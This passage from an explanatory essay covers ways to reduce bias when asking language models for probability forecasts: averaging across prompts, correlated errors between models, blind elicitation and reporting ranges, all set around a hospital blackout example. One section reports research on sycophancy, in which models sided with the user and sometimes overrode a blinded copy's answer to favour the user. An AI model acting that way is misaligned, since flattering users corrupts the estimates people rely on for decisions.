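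The small gains from the two base-rate instructions may not reflect better reasoning. The instructions lowered the average forecast from about 45% to 43%, and lowering forecasts tends to improve scores because most ForecastBench questions resolve no. The model must also choose the reference class, as with the company that runs four regional grids. A user who knows which feature matters, such as separate control rooms, could name it in the prompt, but the user would then be doing the hardest part of the forecasting.

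Better information seems to help more than better instructions. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models tools for searching news and doing calculations, and the Brier scores of all 12 improved. But the researchers kept only questions with enough news coverage to support a forecast, and an unprecedented event may not have that much coverage.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

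Asking in many wordings and averaging the answers is an obvious use of a cheap adviser. To see what it does, write each answer in log-odds as the right answer plus two errors. The error *b* is the same in every wording, while *e* varies from one to the next. Then:

> error of the average = *b* + (average of the *e*'s)

Averaging more answers tends to cancel the *e*'s but doesn't reduce *b*. Suppose the right answer is 0.5%, every prompt includes the squirrel, and the squirrel adds 1.4 to the log-odds. If *e* has a standard deviation of 0.5, a single answer will typically be between 1.2% and 3.3%, and an average of 25 between 1.8% and 2.2%. Averaging therefore gives the hospital manager a much more stable estimate, but one on the wrong side of the threshold.

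Experiments suggest that the shared error is large. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.70 to 0.95 between the errors in repeated estimates of unknown quantities. At 0.70, averaging even an unlimited number of answers would reduce the typical error by only about 16%. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a forecasting tournament about new ventures, combining ten runs of the same model did not improve its forecasts on average.

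Asking several models helps only a little, because they tend to make similar errors. Spiro compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Three forecasts with that correlation are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But all three models also overestimated probabilities, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts can't correct that. These are old models, but newer ones may be no more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds stronger correlations among more accurate models.

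Averaging reduces the effect of anything that differs between the prompts. If the squirrel appears in only one prompt out of twenty, its effect on the average is a twentieth as large as if it appeared in all of them. The prompts should therefore differ in their background material and starting point as well as their wording. Similarly, according to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), averaging one person's repeated estimates helps more when the person reconsiders from a different premise.

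For the blackout, one prompt could start from past power grid failures and another from software faults that spread between organisations. If the estimates were 0.3% and 3%, the manager should ask why they differ before averaging them, because the gap shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of precedents.

### Keeping the user's view out

Bias from the user's own remarks is easier to remove, because the user can leave them out. Telling the model to disregard them is a poor substitute. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two models for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared the answers with those the models gave when the prompt didn't mention race or gender. For GPT-4.1, the average gap in log-odds was:

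| Instruction about race and gender | Gap from the blinded answer |
|---|---|
| None | 3.85 |
| Ignore them | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced some of the systematic preferences for particular groups, but they moved the answers further from those the model would have given without the information. Letting the model send a censored version of the question to a fresh copy of itself did work. The models mostly used the copy's answer, which also greatly reduced their tendency to side with the user. In a minority of cases, they replaced the copy's answer with one that favoured the user.

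The hospital manager can do the same manually by asking in a new conversation that contains no opinions and writing down the answer before discussing it. Recording the answer first matters because Claude Haiku's first price in the follow-up experiment was also a blind recommendation, and it was of little use once the user had persuaded the model to change it.

Blind elicitation can also discard useful evidence. Yuan and colleagues found no measurable gain from showing small models the current human forecast, so withholding it would not have measurably hurt their estimates, but a stronger model might make better use of it. The manager might also wrongly leave out the story of the tainted software update that shut down the booking systems of several hundred hospitals. The manager can avoid these losses by asking the model for an estimate both with and without the doubtful material. If the material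 raises the estimate from 0.5% to 2%, the manager can ask whether it is strong enough evidence to multiply the odds by roughly four. Neither version removes a bias that comes from training or from the question itself.

### Reporting a range

A range can show that an estimate doesn't settle the decision. If the answers run from 0.3% to 3%, they fall on both sides of the hospital group's threshold, which a single figure of 2% would conceal. A range built from separate answers to varied prompts is better than one the model gives itself, because models' own ranges tend to be too narrow. Asking for several estimates at once has had mixed results. Even a range built from separate answers gives only a minimum for the uncertainty, because it leaves out any error the answers all share.

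The manager still has to decide, and should use the plain average of the estimates because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. If 0.3% and 3% seem equally likely to be right, their average is 1.65%, so the hospitals should buy the storage. Averaging the log-odds instead gives about 0.95%, which would wrongly lead the manager not to buy it.

It may be more useful to ask what would have to be true for the probability to exceed 1%. If attackers have a 10% chance of bringing down one of the three American grids, the probability of losing all three exceeds 1% only if the failure would then spread to the other two more than 10% of the time. Engineers can investigate that by looking at what equipment and software the grids share. A model can help them find places to look, and that help is equally useful whether the model's own estimate was 0.5% or 2%.
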